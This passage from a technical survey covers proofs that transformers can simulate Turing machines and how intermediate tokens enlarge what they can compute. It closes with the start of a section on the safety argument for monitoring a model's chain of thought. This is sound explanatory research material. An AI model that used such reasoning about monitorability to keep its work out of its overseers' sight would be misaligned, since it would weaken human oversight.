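Hard attention lets the decoder copy a symbol from exactly one earlier step. Softmax applied to the same scores would spread its weight over the whole history. At i = 5 in the example run, the decoder should retrieve the x from step 4 and ignore the b from step 2. Their scores are −0.0004 and −0.0010, so softmax gives each of them about 18 percent of the weight, hardly more than the 16.7 percent each would get if all six steps were weighted equally.

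Multiplying the scores by a constant would help, but the factor would have to grow with the length of the run. Here, a factor of about 1,050 would give step 4 twice the weight of step 2. In the hardest case at a thousand steps, the factor would have to be about 5 · 10¹⁴.

Another reason the 2019 framework excludes softmax is that softmax values are generally not rational numbers. In the journal version, Pérez and colleagues call hard attention crucial for their proofs in their current form and describe the extension to softmax as a challenging open problem. Later proofs for softmax use different constructions.

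The proof also depends on the absolute value in its attention score. Without it, the decoder could not even copy the input, because the dot product for input position k is k − (i+1). This is largest for the last position, so the decoder would copy the last input symbol at every step.

Chiang and colleagues use a parabola score in their lecture slides to show that an ordinary dot product can achieve the same result with a different positional encoding. Some later papers still allow the score to be transformed. In *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), for example, each attention head passes its scores through a small neural network before comparing them.

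### The positional encoding and the residual connections

The encoding of position i contains i, 1/i and 1/i². The decoder needs i to match steps with input positions and to detect the end of the input, 1/i to compare cells whose positions are available only as fractions, and 1/i² for the small correction that breaks ties between visits in favour of the latest one.

The feed-forward networks could not compute the fractions from i by themselves. They compute piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces, and any such function is linear once i is large enough, whereas 1/i never becomes linear. The framework also excludes the sines and cosines of the original transformer, because it allows only rational functions.

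Other encodings avoid the shrinking gaps. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021) uses binary codes to look up input positions. With +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0, position 5 (binary 101) has the code (1, −1, 1). The dot product of this code with itself is 3, and with the code for position 7 (binary 111) it is 1. A wrong position scores at least 2 less than the right one, however long the sequence. But the vector needs one entry for every binary digit, so a million positions require 20 entries, whereas the 2019 encoding has four for inputs and runs of any length. For unbounded runs, binary codes therefore give a family of growing networks instead of a single one.

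The residual connections preserve information that attention would otherwise overwrite. In the second decoder layer, attention gives equal weight to every position to average the moves. The residual connection then adds this average to the vector that already holds the next state and the written symbol. Without the residual connection, the layer could pass on only the result of attention, and any state information in that result would be an average over all the steps so far. A different construction might avoid this problem.

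### What changed in the 2021 version

In *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), Pérez and colleagues reuse their 2019 simulation but tighten the definition of a transformer. Under the 2019 definition, an output could be any vector of rational numbers, so a single output could hold an unlimited amount of information, such as a whole tape in the digits of one number. The 2021 definition rules this out by requiring all outputs to come from a finite alphabet.

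This change makes the outputs tokens like those of a language model. The proof did not have to change, because the construction already produced only finitely many different outputs. A transformer that meets the new requirement has to record its computation in the sequence of tokens, so the theorem fits scratchpads more closely.

The theorem in the journal version specifies how many layers and which positional encoding are enough, details that the 2019 paper gave only in the proof. The journal version also leaves out the Neural GPU and adds the corollary on running time.

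The meaning of "Turing complete" also shifts slightly. In 2019 the networks had to accept *exactly* the languages that Turing machines recognise, so a Turing machine also had to be able to simulate every such network. It can, because the arithmetic is rational and the embeddings and the accepting set are computable. The machine calculates the outputs one by one and checks whether each is in the accepting set.

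The 2021 definition requires only that the networks accept at least these languages. It calls the languages "decidable", although the paper's definition of acceptance lets a machine run forever on strings that it does not accept. Such languages are usually called "semi-decidable", and according to a remark after the theorem, the proof covers all of them.

### Sparse attention and models without an encoder

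The theorem does not depend on full attention. In *Big Bird*, each token attends to its neighbours, a few randomly chosen tokens and a few *global* tokens, which themselves attend to the whole sequence. The number of comparisons therefore grows linearly with the length of the sequence rather than quadratically.

*Big Bird* proves Turing completeness for a sparse encoder and a sparse decoder under the conditions of the 2019 theorem, including arbitrary precision. But it also shows that, for one natural task, any sufficiently sparse attention mechanism needs polynomially more layers than full attention.

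Roberts proves that an encoder is also unnecessary, since decoder-only transformers are Turing complete even with a single layer and a single attention head. The proof simulates a recurrent neural network instead of a Turing machine. Each vector in the sequence has room for the network's hidden state, one input symbol, a position number, a step counter and a flag for the end of the input.

At step t, the attention head retrieves input symbol t from the prompt. The feed-forward network then computes the next hidden state and increments the counters, and the model appends the resulting vector to the sequence. Since recurrent networks are Turing complete, decoder-only transformers are too.

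The proof requires vectors with more entries than a token's embedding, because the hidden state and the input symbol have to reach the feed-forward network together. Roberts concludes that a decoder-only model can be Turing complete only if its vectors have these extra entries or its embeddings can be compressed without loss.

The construction removes the encoder and two of the three decoder layers but still assumes hard attention, the score −|i − t| and unlimited precision. The vectors that the model feeds back contain hidden states, which in a Turing-complete recurrent network can take infinitely many values. The vectors are therefore not tokens from a finite alphabet, and the construction would not satisfy the 2021 definition. It shows that the decoder-only architecture is powerful enough for Turing completeness in principle, but it resembles a written scratchpad less closely than the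 three-layer proof does.

### The result without its assumptions

Accounts of the theorem often omit its conditions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, discuss language models' difficulty in keeping track of changing values. They report that Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that the transformer architecture can simulate a Turing machine, and they infer that nothing fundamental prevents transformers from keeping track of such values. They suggest that transformers may need only the right prompt or training data. The passage does not mention hard attention, unlimited precision or the need to attend to every earlier output.

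The textbook rightly adds that what is possible in theory may be neither easy nor efficient, but the inference has other problems too. The theorem relies on specially constructed weights, and a prompt doesn't change a trained model's weights. A trained model also uses softmax, stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits and has a limited context window. Any one of these would make the 2019 construction fail once a run became long enough, so the construction cannot show that a better prompt would let such a model keep track of changing values.

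## A 2020 proof that stores the tape in the digits of a number

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, give a shorter proof of the 2019 theorem's conclusion. Their transformer simulates a recurrent neural network, and recurrent networks were already known to simulate any Turing machine. They keep the main assumptions of the 2019 proof, including hard attention and exact rational numbers, but store the whole tape in a single vector, whereas the 2019 proof spreads the tape's history over the outputs.

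### A stack as a fraction

A recurrent network has a fixed number of units, each holding one number, and these numbers form its *hidden state*. At every step the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next input symbol by multiplying, adding and then clipping each result to the range from 0 to 1. Because a tape can grow without limit while the number of units stays fixed, the network has to store the tape in the numbers themselves.

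*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) first splits the tape at the head and treats the two parts as stacks. A stack is a list that changes only at its top, where a push adds a symbol and a pop removes one. The first stack can hold the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest on top, and the second can hold the cell under the head and everything to its right. To write a symbol and move right, the machine pops the second stack and pushes the new symbol onto the first.

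Each stack of 0s and 1s then becomes a fraction in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, with the top symbol first after the point. An empty stack is the number 0. The stack 10, with the 1 on top, is 0.31 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

If q is the fraction and σ clips a number to the range from 0 to 1, the operations are:

- push 0: q/4 + 1/4
- push 1: q/4 + 3/4
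- read the top symbol: σ(4q − 2)
- pop: 4q − 2·(top symbol) − 1
- test whether the stack is non-empty: σ(4q)

A push shifts all digits one place to the right and puts a new digit directly after the point. A pop shifts them back and subtracts the digit that has moved in front of the point. The table shows what happens to the stack 10 when a 0 is pushed and the stack is then emptied.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Stack afterwards |
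|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/4 + 1/16 | 13/16 | 10 |
| Push 0 | 13/64 + 1/4 | 29/64 | 010 |
| Read | σ(29/16 − 2) = σ(−3/16) | 0 | 010 |
| Pop | 29/16 − 0 − 1 | 13/16 | 10 |
| Read | σ(13/4 − 2) = σ(5/4) | 1 | 10 |
| Pop | 13/4 − 2 − 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Read | σ(1 − 2) = σ(−1) | 0 | 0 |
| Pop | 1 − 0 − 1 | 0 | empty |

The top symbol of a stack is readable because the encoding leaves a gap between stacks with 0 on top and stacks with 1 on top. The value q of a stack is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2 if the top symbol is 0, and at least 3/4 if it is 1. So 4q − 2 is either negative or at least 1, and clipping gives exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. The stacks 0111 and 1000 would be 7/16 and 8/16, and longer stacks can be arbitrarily close together, so no single clipped linear function could give exactly the top symbol for every stack.

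The network also has to choose which operation to apply. Its units can only add, so it can't multiply each candidate result by 1 or 0. Siegelmann and Sontag instead use a control signal c, which is 0 or 1, and compute σ(q + c − 1), which equals q when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. Their construction shows that a universal network doesn't need products, as the computer scientist Jordan Pollack had conjectured it would. The final function of the 2019 transformer chooses between symbols in much the same way.

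The 1992 network takes four steps for each step of the machine, plus some time to load the input. With 1,058 units it can run a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine given a description of it. An earlier version, in *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991), used a unary encoding that made the simulation exponentially slower. Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 journal version needs only one network step per machine step, and 886 units for the universal network.

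All these networks keep running after the input ends, for as long as the machine they simulate does. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that this makes them more powerful than recurrent networks as normally used, which take one step per input symbol. The extra steps correspond to a transformer's intermediate tokens.

### From the recurrent network to the transformer

In the 2020 construction, output t of the decoder contains the recurrent network's hidden state after t steps. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, the hidden state contains a one-hot vector for the machine's state and a fraction for each of the two stacks. The transformer needs one encoder layer and one decoder layer, each with a single attention head. At each step, the decoder fetches the next input symbol from the encoder, as the 2019 decoder does, and its feed-forward network computes the next hidden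 state. After the last input symbol, attention keeps returning an end marker.

Bhattamishra and colleagues set the values in the decoder's attention to its own earlier outputs to zero, so this attention contributes nothing and the residual connection passes on the latest output unchanged. Output t + 1 therefore depends only on output t and the input, and deleting every older output would not affect the run. In the 2019 construction, deleting those outputs would erase both the head's position and the tape.

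A second theorem uses masks but no positional encodings. The masks also cover the decoder's attention to the encoder, so at step t the decoder sees the input only up to symbol t. The first decoder layer computes each symbol's share of the symbols seen so far and compares it with the share one step earlier. Only the newest symbol's share can have risen. If the input is aba after a start marker, the share of a's rises from 1/3 to 2/4 at the last symbol, while the share of b's falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The second layer then attends to all the a's seen so far. Their values are identical, so their average is the value of a.

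This does not contradict the 2019 result that transformers without positional encodings are too weak, because the decoder in that framework does not mask the input. The new construction also uses an ordinary dot product as its score, without the absolute value. However, to keep retrieving the end marker, it stores 1/2ᵗ, which takes t bits after the binary point. Bhattamishra and colleagues remark that simpler choices may be possible.

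### Precision that grows with space

In base 4, each symbol takes two bits, so a stack of 500 symbols needs a fraction 1,000 bits long. The precision needed in the first 2020 construction therefore grows in proportion to the space the machine uses. In the 2019 proof, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, by about five bits each time the number of steps doubles. For a tape with two symbols, the table lists the bits needed to store the longest possible stack in the 2020 proof and to tell two visits to a cell apart in the 2019 proof.

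| Steps | Cells used | 2019 proof | 2020 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 100 bits | 40 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The 2020 proof needs less precision than the 2019 proof when a machine runs for a long time on a short tape, for instance when it counts to a million in binary. For most other computations it needs far more.

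Any encoding that stores the whole tape in one vector of fixed size needs precision that grows with the tape. A tape of s binary cells can have 2ˢ different contents, while a vector of d numbers with p bits each can take at most 2ᵈᵖ different values, so p must be at least s/d. In *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues (1993) prove a corresponding theorem for recurrent networks. For any reasonable bound S(n) that is at least the input length n, networks with precision proportional to S(n) accept exactly the languages that Turing machines accept in space proportional to S(n).

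Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, built a working version of the recurrent network. The one-layer variant uses base 40 and stores each stack in a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 bits for the digits. Every pop multiplies any rounding error by 40, which limits this variant to about nine reliable pops, enough to check whether the parentheses match in an eight-character input. The library also includes the transformer from *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, which uses binary codes instead of fractions. Bates reports that the transformer's arithmetic is exact even with 32-bit numbers.

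Strobl and colleagues say that results using real or rational numbers have made recurrent networks look stronger in theory than they are in practice. The 2020 transformer uses the encoding from those results and has the same problem.

### Which proof applies to scratchpads

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each scratchpad token carries at most 17 bits, so a single token can't hold a hidden state with a 1,000-bit fraction.

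The 2020 construction would fail if its outputs were rounded to a finite set. Each output depends only on the previous output and the current input symbol, so the transformer would become a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no tape. The 2019 construction already uses a finite set of outputs and recovers the tape from their order. Of the two proofs, only the 2019 one shows that a sequence of discrete tokens can serve as a Turing machine's memory.

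The 2019 transformer never packs a tape into the digits of a number, and Pérez and colleagues call their proof "a direct simulation of a Turing machine". Their paper can obscure this difference because they describe it as a study of Turing completeness "à la Siegelmann & Sontag". Their construction does resemble Siegelmann and Sontag's in having a fixed number of units and no external memory, but the paper's phrase "dense representations" describes the 2020 transformer better than the 2019 one.

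### Which components are necessary

The 2020 construction is simple enough that Bhattamishra and colleagues could examine which of its parts a Turing-complete transformer can do without. Many of the parts are interchangeable. The encoder's attention and the decoder's attention to its own outputs only have to pass their input on, and either the attention head or the residual connection around it can do that. In the encoder's feed-forward block, either the network or its residual connection is enough.

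They find three parts necessary:

- the decoder's attention to the encoder, which is its only access to the input;
- the decoder's feed-forward network, the only part that can compute something new from the input and earlier results;
- the residual connection around the decoder's attention to the encoder.

The last item addresses a question the 2019 paper left open, whether residual connections are essential. Without this residual connection, the feed-forward network receives only what attention returns from the encoder. Hard attention returns the average of some non-empty subset of the n encoder vectors, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets. With three input vectors, the feed-forward network can therefore receive at most seven different vectors, however long the decoder runs. Bhattamishra and colleagues give a task that this limit makes impossible, in which the network is given a small number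 Δ and must output 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on up to 1. If Δ is less than 1/2ⁿ, the task requires more different outputs than the network can produce.

The argument holds for that task, but it is less convincing as a proof that the network is not Turing complete. Turing completeness here concerns the languages a network accepts, and the 2019 transformer uses only a few dozen different outputs because it stores the tape in their sequence. A complete proof would have to show that a decoder without this residual connection cannot do something similar. The count of 2ⁿ − 1 also depends on hard attention, since softmax can mix the same vectors in infinitely many proportions.

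### The experiments

Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained transformers with and without this connection. For comparison, they also removed the residual connection around the decoder's attention to its own outputs, which is dispensable according to their analysis. In the copying task, the models had to reproduce sentences of 5 to 12 words, with 40,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. In the counting task, the models received a number between 0 and 100 and had to produce the next five. The models for both tasks had one layer and one head per attention block. For translation, they tuned models with one to four layers on two standard datasets with about 153,000 and 133,000 training sentences.

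The scores are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a text matches a reference, up to a maximum of 100.

| Model | Copying | Counting | German–English | English–Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.9 | 28.8 |
| Without the residual connection around attention to the encoder | 99.7 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Without the residual connection around attention to earlier outputs | 99.7 | 99.8 | 30.6 | 27.2 |

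Given 42, the model without the crucial connection output 27 five times. This was almost inevitable because the encoder receives a single number. Softmax, like hard attention, must give that number all the weight, so the feed-forward network gets the same vector at every step. The experiment confirms the argument for one input vector but does not test it for longer inputs, where the limit does not apply to softmax.

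The translation results are less conclusive. Removing the crucial connection lowered scores by 8.8 and 7.0 points, while removing the other lowered them by 2.3 and 1.6. This fits the analysis, but residual connections were invented to make deep networks easier to train, so some of the drop may come from poorer learning.

Another experiment compared positional encodings with masks alone. Both models learned to copy sentences of 5 to 12 words and were then tested on sentences of up to 30. The model with positional encodings had learned that the thirteenth token always ends the sentence, and it never produced more than 12 words. The masked model handled longer sentences, though it also got worse on the longest ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues nevertheless advise against replacing positional encodings with masks. Since both kinds of transformer are Turing complete, they attribute any difference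 in performance to learning.

Bhattamishra and colleagues draw the same conclusion about transformers and recurrent networks, which recognise the same languages according to their theorems. That equivalence assumes unlimited precision. With a fixed number of bits, recurrent networks can still recognise every regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise). The researchers expect their transformer to recognise many of these but not necessarily all, because its position numbers need more bits as the input grows. In real models, a difference in performance could therefore also reflect a difference in what the two architectures can compute.

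## How computing power grows with the number of intermediate tokens

The 2019 theorem sets no limit on the number of outputs a transformer can produce. Later work limits the number of intermediate tokens to a function of the input length n and studies which problems a transformer can still solve.

The running example in this section is a shelf of five books, A to E. The input is a list of n instructions, each either p ("swap the first two books") or r ("move the last book to the front"), and the task is to give the final order.

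| Instruction | start | p | r | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the books | ABCDE | BACDE | EBACD | BEACD | DBEAC |

Five books have 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states solves the problem in one step per instruction. The sequence of instructions matters, because p followed by r gives EBACD, but r followed by p gives AEBCD. Combinations of p and r can produce every rearrangement, so the task amounts to multiplying permutations of five objects, a standard test case in this field.

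### Without intermediate tokens

Theorists describe a single pass of a transformer as a *circuit*, a network of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

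Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results using two complexity classes, AC⁰ and TC⁰. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may read any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate lets it check whether at least k of the other inputs are 1, so TC⁰ circuits can count.

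A transformer with log precision and no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. Attention's average over n positions is the hardest operation for a circuit to reproduce, but majority gates can add n numbers of about log n bits each in constant depth. The model has a fixed number of layers, so the circuit for the whole model also has constant depth, and a longer input only makes it wider.

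For the bookshelf, a circuit can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 levels for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. The class NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of this logarithmic depth, built from gates with at most two inputs. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has no obvious way to provide a growing number of levels.

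Some versions of the problem have a shortcut. If every instruction is r, only the number of instructions matters, and 1,003 of them have the same effect as three. TC⁰ circuits can also solve the problem for four books, because the rearrangements of four objects form a *solvable* group, which breaks down into stages where counting is enough. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the products of all such groups among the problems in TC⁰. The rearrangements of five objects do not break down this way. In 1986, David Barrington proved that AC⁰ circuits can translate every problem in NC¹ into a product of permutations of five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the bookshelf problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹.

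Most complexity theorists believe that they cannot, but no one has proved it. The classes form a chain,

AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P,

where L contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory, NL is the counterpart for machines that may guess, and P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. Only the first step has a proof that the classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, still list even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open.

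A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates easily into it. Complete problems are natural candidates for problems that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass.

| Problem | Where it lies | Out of reach of one pass at log precision? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even (parity)? | In TC⁰, provably outside AC⁰ | Not ruled out |
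| Final order of five books | Complete for NC¹ | Yes, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Is there a path between two nodes of a directed graph? | Complete for NL | Yes, if TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| What does a given circuit output on a given input? | Complete for P | Yes, if TC⁰ ≠ P |

The limit on depth also appears in training. He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply permutations from A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Even with the correct running product as a training target at every position, models without intermediate tokens tracked the product for only about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

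### One token per machine step

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that intermediate tokens remove this limit. For every Turing machine that takes at most t(n) steps, where t(n) is at most polynomial, they construct a log-precision decoder that simulates the machine in t(n) tokens and then writes out the contents of the machine's output tape, one symbol per token.

Their machines have a read-only input tape, several work tapes and an output tape. Each token records the new state, the symbols written and the head moves. The decoder recovers the head positions and the symbols under the heads from these tokens, much as the 2019 decoder does.

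The bookshelf problem needs only a simpler version without work tapes. Each token records the current order of the books. In each pass, the decoder looks up the next instruction in the prompt, and a feed-forward network applies a 240-entry table, with one entry for each combination of order and instruction. A thousand instructions therefore take about a thousand tokens and the same number of layers as ten instructions.

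### The layer-norm hash

To match fractions such as 2/4 and 2/3, which both stand for cell 2, the 2019 proof needs an absolute value in the attention score and a special positional encoding.

Merrill and Sabharwal instead use layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that the 2019 model leaves out. In their definition, it subtracts the mean from the entries of a vector and divides the result by its length. Their *layer-norm hash* of two numbers x and y is

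φ(x, y) = layer-norm(x, y, −x, −y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²).

The mean of the four entries is already zero, so only the division has an effect. If both numbers are multiplied by the same positive factor, the length grows by that factor too, and the hash stays the same. For cell 2,

φ(2/4, 1/4) = φ(2/3, 1/3) = φ(2, 1) ≈ (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32).

The different denominators have disappeared, and the decoder can compare the cells with an ordinary dot product. For cells q and k, it is

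φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This is 1 if q and k are the same and smaller otherwise. If the head is about to move to cell 2, the scores are as follows.

| Cell of the earlier visit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.447 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.976 |

Hard attention therefore selects a visit to cell 2, without an absolute value.

The hash also makes the special positional encoding unnecessary, because the decoder can compute the only fraction it needs, 1/i. Each position attends equally to all i earlier tokens, with a value of 1 at the marker that begins the sequence and 0 everywhere else, so the average is 1/i. The average of the head moves gives the cell number divided by i, and the hash of these two fractions identifies the cell. The model never has to represent i itself, which matters because layer normalisation keeps vectors at a fixed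 length and so prevents a model from passing on a number that grows without limit. The causal mask supplies the information about order, and the theorem holds with or without positional encodings.

All earlier visits to the right cell score exactly 1, so the decoder needs a tie-breaker. It subtracts a small penalty that falls with the step number, so the latest visit scores highest. The penalty also comes from attention. Heads that skip the first few tokens provide 1/(i−1), 1/(i−2) and 1/(i−3), and differences of such fractions shrink quickly, as in 1/(i−1) − 1/i = 1/(i(i−1)). Taking differences three times and dividing by 100 gives a penalty of

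6 / (100 · i(i−1)(i−2)(i−3)).

It has to be this small because the scores of neighbouring cells are close together. For cells 999 and 1,000, the dot product is only about 5 · 10⁻¹³ below 1, and resolving that gap takes about 41 bits. The number of bits still grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, so log precision is enough.

Attention returns the selected cell's hash together with the symbol. If this hash differs from the target cell's, the head has never visited the target cell, and the decoder reads a blank.

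The construction is closer to real language models than the 2019 one, but it keeps some idealisations. It uses average-hard attention and a strict causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to itself. It also applies layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector, whereas standard transformers normalise the whole vector.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial numbers of tokens

The simulation gives a lower bound on the transformer's power, since with t(n) intermediate tokens it can do everything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove two upper bounds by simulating the transformer on a Turing machine.

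One of these bounds limits the time a machine needs to simulate the transformer. The machine runs n + t(n) passes, and each pass compares a query with at most n + t(n) keys. Each comparison takes few steps because the numbers have only logarithmically many bits. The simulation therefore takes time on the order of n² + t(n)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The other bound limits memory. The machine stores only the generated tokens and recomputes everything else as needed. Each pass lies in TC⁰ and therefore needs only logarithmic working memory, so the total memory is proportional to t(n) + log n.

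| Intermediate tokens | Enough for | Upper bound | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | No known gain | TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About n | All regular languages and all problems solvable in linear time | Linear memory and roughly quadratic time | Yes |
| About n² | Paths in directed graphs | Roughly n⁴ time | Yes |
| Polynomially many | All of P | P | Yes |

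**Logarithmically many tokens.** The memory bound places these models in L. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lowers the limit to TC⁰. Suppose the model writes 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, for an input of a million symbols. There are only about a million possible sequences of such tokens, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel, which keeps its depth constant. For each sequence, it checks whether every token is the one the model would produce after the tokens before it. Exactly one sequence passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that belongs to it. Therefore, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed multiple of log n tokens is enough to track the books through n instructions for every n.

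**Linearly many tokens** are enough for the bookshelf problem and every other problem that a finite automaton can solve. The upper bounds still limit what a model can do with this many tokens. It could recognise all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, only if some algorithm could parse them in roughly quadratic time. The best known algorithms are slower, taking about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

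With polynomially many intermediate tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. The proof uses a simulation in each direction. If a problem is in P, some Turing machine solves it within a polynomial number of steps, say n³, and a transformer can simulate that machine with n³ tokens. Conversely, if a transformer solves a problem with n³ tokens, a Turing machine can simulate it in roughly n⁶ steps. Squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial, so the problem is in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

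Merrill and Sabharwal expect polynomially many passes through a large model to be intractable in practice. For an input of a thousand symbols, n³ is a billion tokens. Transformers limited to polynomially many tokens are also not Turing complete, since some problems that Turing machines can solve provably take more than polynomial time. For those problems, the number of tokens has to grow faster than any polynomial.

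### Constant precision and circuits

Real models do not use more bits per number for longer inputs, so Li and colleagues keep the precision constant and round after every operation. Such models can solve only problems in AC⁰ if they produce no intermediate tokens or only logarithmically many.

This is because a rounded sum cannot hold an exact count of any size. If the largest number a model can store is 15, a running total that reaches 15 stays there, however many 1s follow. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute parity, and the bookshelf problem contains parity. The instruction p is a single swap, while r has the same effect as four swaps of neighbouring books, so the final order shows whether the number of p's was even. At constant precision, a single pass therefore fails on the bookshelf problem once the list is long enough, and this does not depend on any conjecture.

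With intermediate tokens, a transformer with constant precision can evaluate any circuit, using about one token per gate. For example, a circuit might have inputs x₁ and x₂, with gate 3 computing NOT x₁ and gate 4 computing x₂ AND gate 3. On the input 0, 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3, then 1 for gate 4. At each position, the positional encoding specifies the type of the next gate and the indices of its inputs. Attention fetches the two input values from anywhere in the sequence, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. The next pass can read the resulting token in its lowest layer, so the depth of the circuit no longer matters. For the bookshelf, each instruction takes a fixed number of gates, and the total number of tokens is again proportional to n.

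With polynomially many tokens, transformers can therefore solve every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve, a class called P/poly. This class contains P and also some undecidable problems, because the circuits need not be produced by an algorithm. The 2019 framework, by contrast, requires a computable positional encoding. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length n, with vectors that grow in proportion to log n so that each position can have its own encoding. Their theorem therefore applies to a family of transformers that grow with the input, even though their precision is fixed. Models whose size and precision never grow require a different proof.

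Li and colleagues also trained three groups of transformers to multiply permutations of five objects. The first group learned to predict only the answer. The second also learned to predict the running product at each input position, but could not read its predictions back. The third wrote the running products as intermediate tokens. Only the third group solved the task well. Accuracy in the other two was mostly around 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Since the second group was trained on the same running products as the third, the third group's advantage came from being able to read them back.

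### How many tokens a problem needs

For the bookshelf, a linear number of tokens is enough, and a logarithmic number is not if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. This leaves open whether, say, √n tokens would be enough. Few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are known, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out. The most detailed are in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It studies *unique* hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one position rather than averaging over several.

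They prove that parity of N bits then requires a number of tokens proportional to N. Even though each head can read only one position, the proof has to rule out shortcuts that avoid reading the bits one at a time. The AND of N bits, for example, also depends on every bit, but a single head can compute it by looking for a 0.

Suppose a model could compute parity with far fewer than N tokens. Amiri and colleagues fix some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Every number inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however large N is. Next, they fix the few bits that influence each intermediate token. This settles all the tokens, including the answer, but leaves most of the input free because there are so few tokens. Flipping any free bit would change the parity but not the answer, so the answer would be wrong for one of the two inputs.

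The same method shows that regular languages in AC⁰ need no intermediate tokens, while all other regular languages need linearly many. The bookshelf problem contains parity, so it needs linearly many. Writing down the order after every instruction is therefore optimal in this model, up to a constant factor.

| Problem | Tokens needed, up to a constant factor | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
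| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Final order of five books after N instructions | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Paths in an acyclic graph with V nodes and E edges | E log V | E log V |

These bounds do not rely on an unproven conjecture, but they depend on the restricted form of attention. Parity, multiplication and the median all lie in TC⁰, so a sufficiently wide model with log precision and the ability to average could in principle solve them without intermediate tokens. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another type of transformer could be trained to solve such problems with much shorter chains.

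Their experiments suggest that trained models can shorten a chain somewhat. Transformers learned parity on inputs of up to 500 bits when the chain contained at least about every third running result. In a similar test on permutations from A₅, He and colleagues found that models failed unless they wrote every running product. The theory does not explain this failure, because one pass can in principle apply two permutations at once by using a larger but still finite lookup table. The difficulty probably lies in training.

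Filler tokens, such as dots, are a poor substitute for intermediate tokens that the model computes. With unique hard attention, the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in N to help with parity. At log precision, a model with polynomially many dots stays within TC⁰, because the dots are fixed in advance and one pass can process them all in parallel.

### The argument for monitoring chains of thought

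Some AI safety researchers hope to detect unwanted behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Their argument depends partly on the limited depth of a single pass. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that for transformers "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks", because a long series of dependent steps has to pass through tokens.

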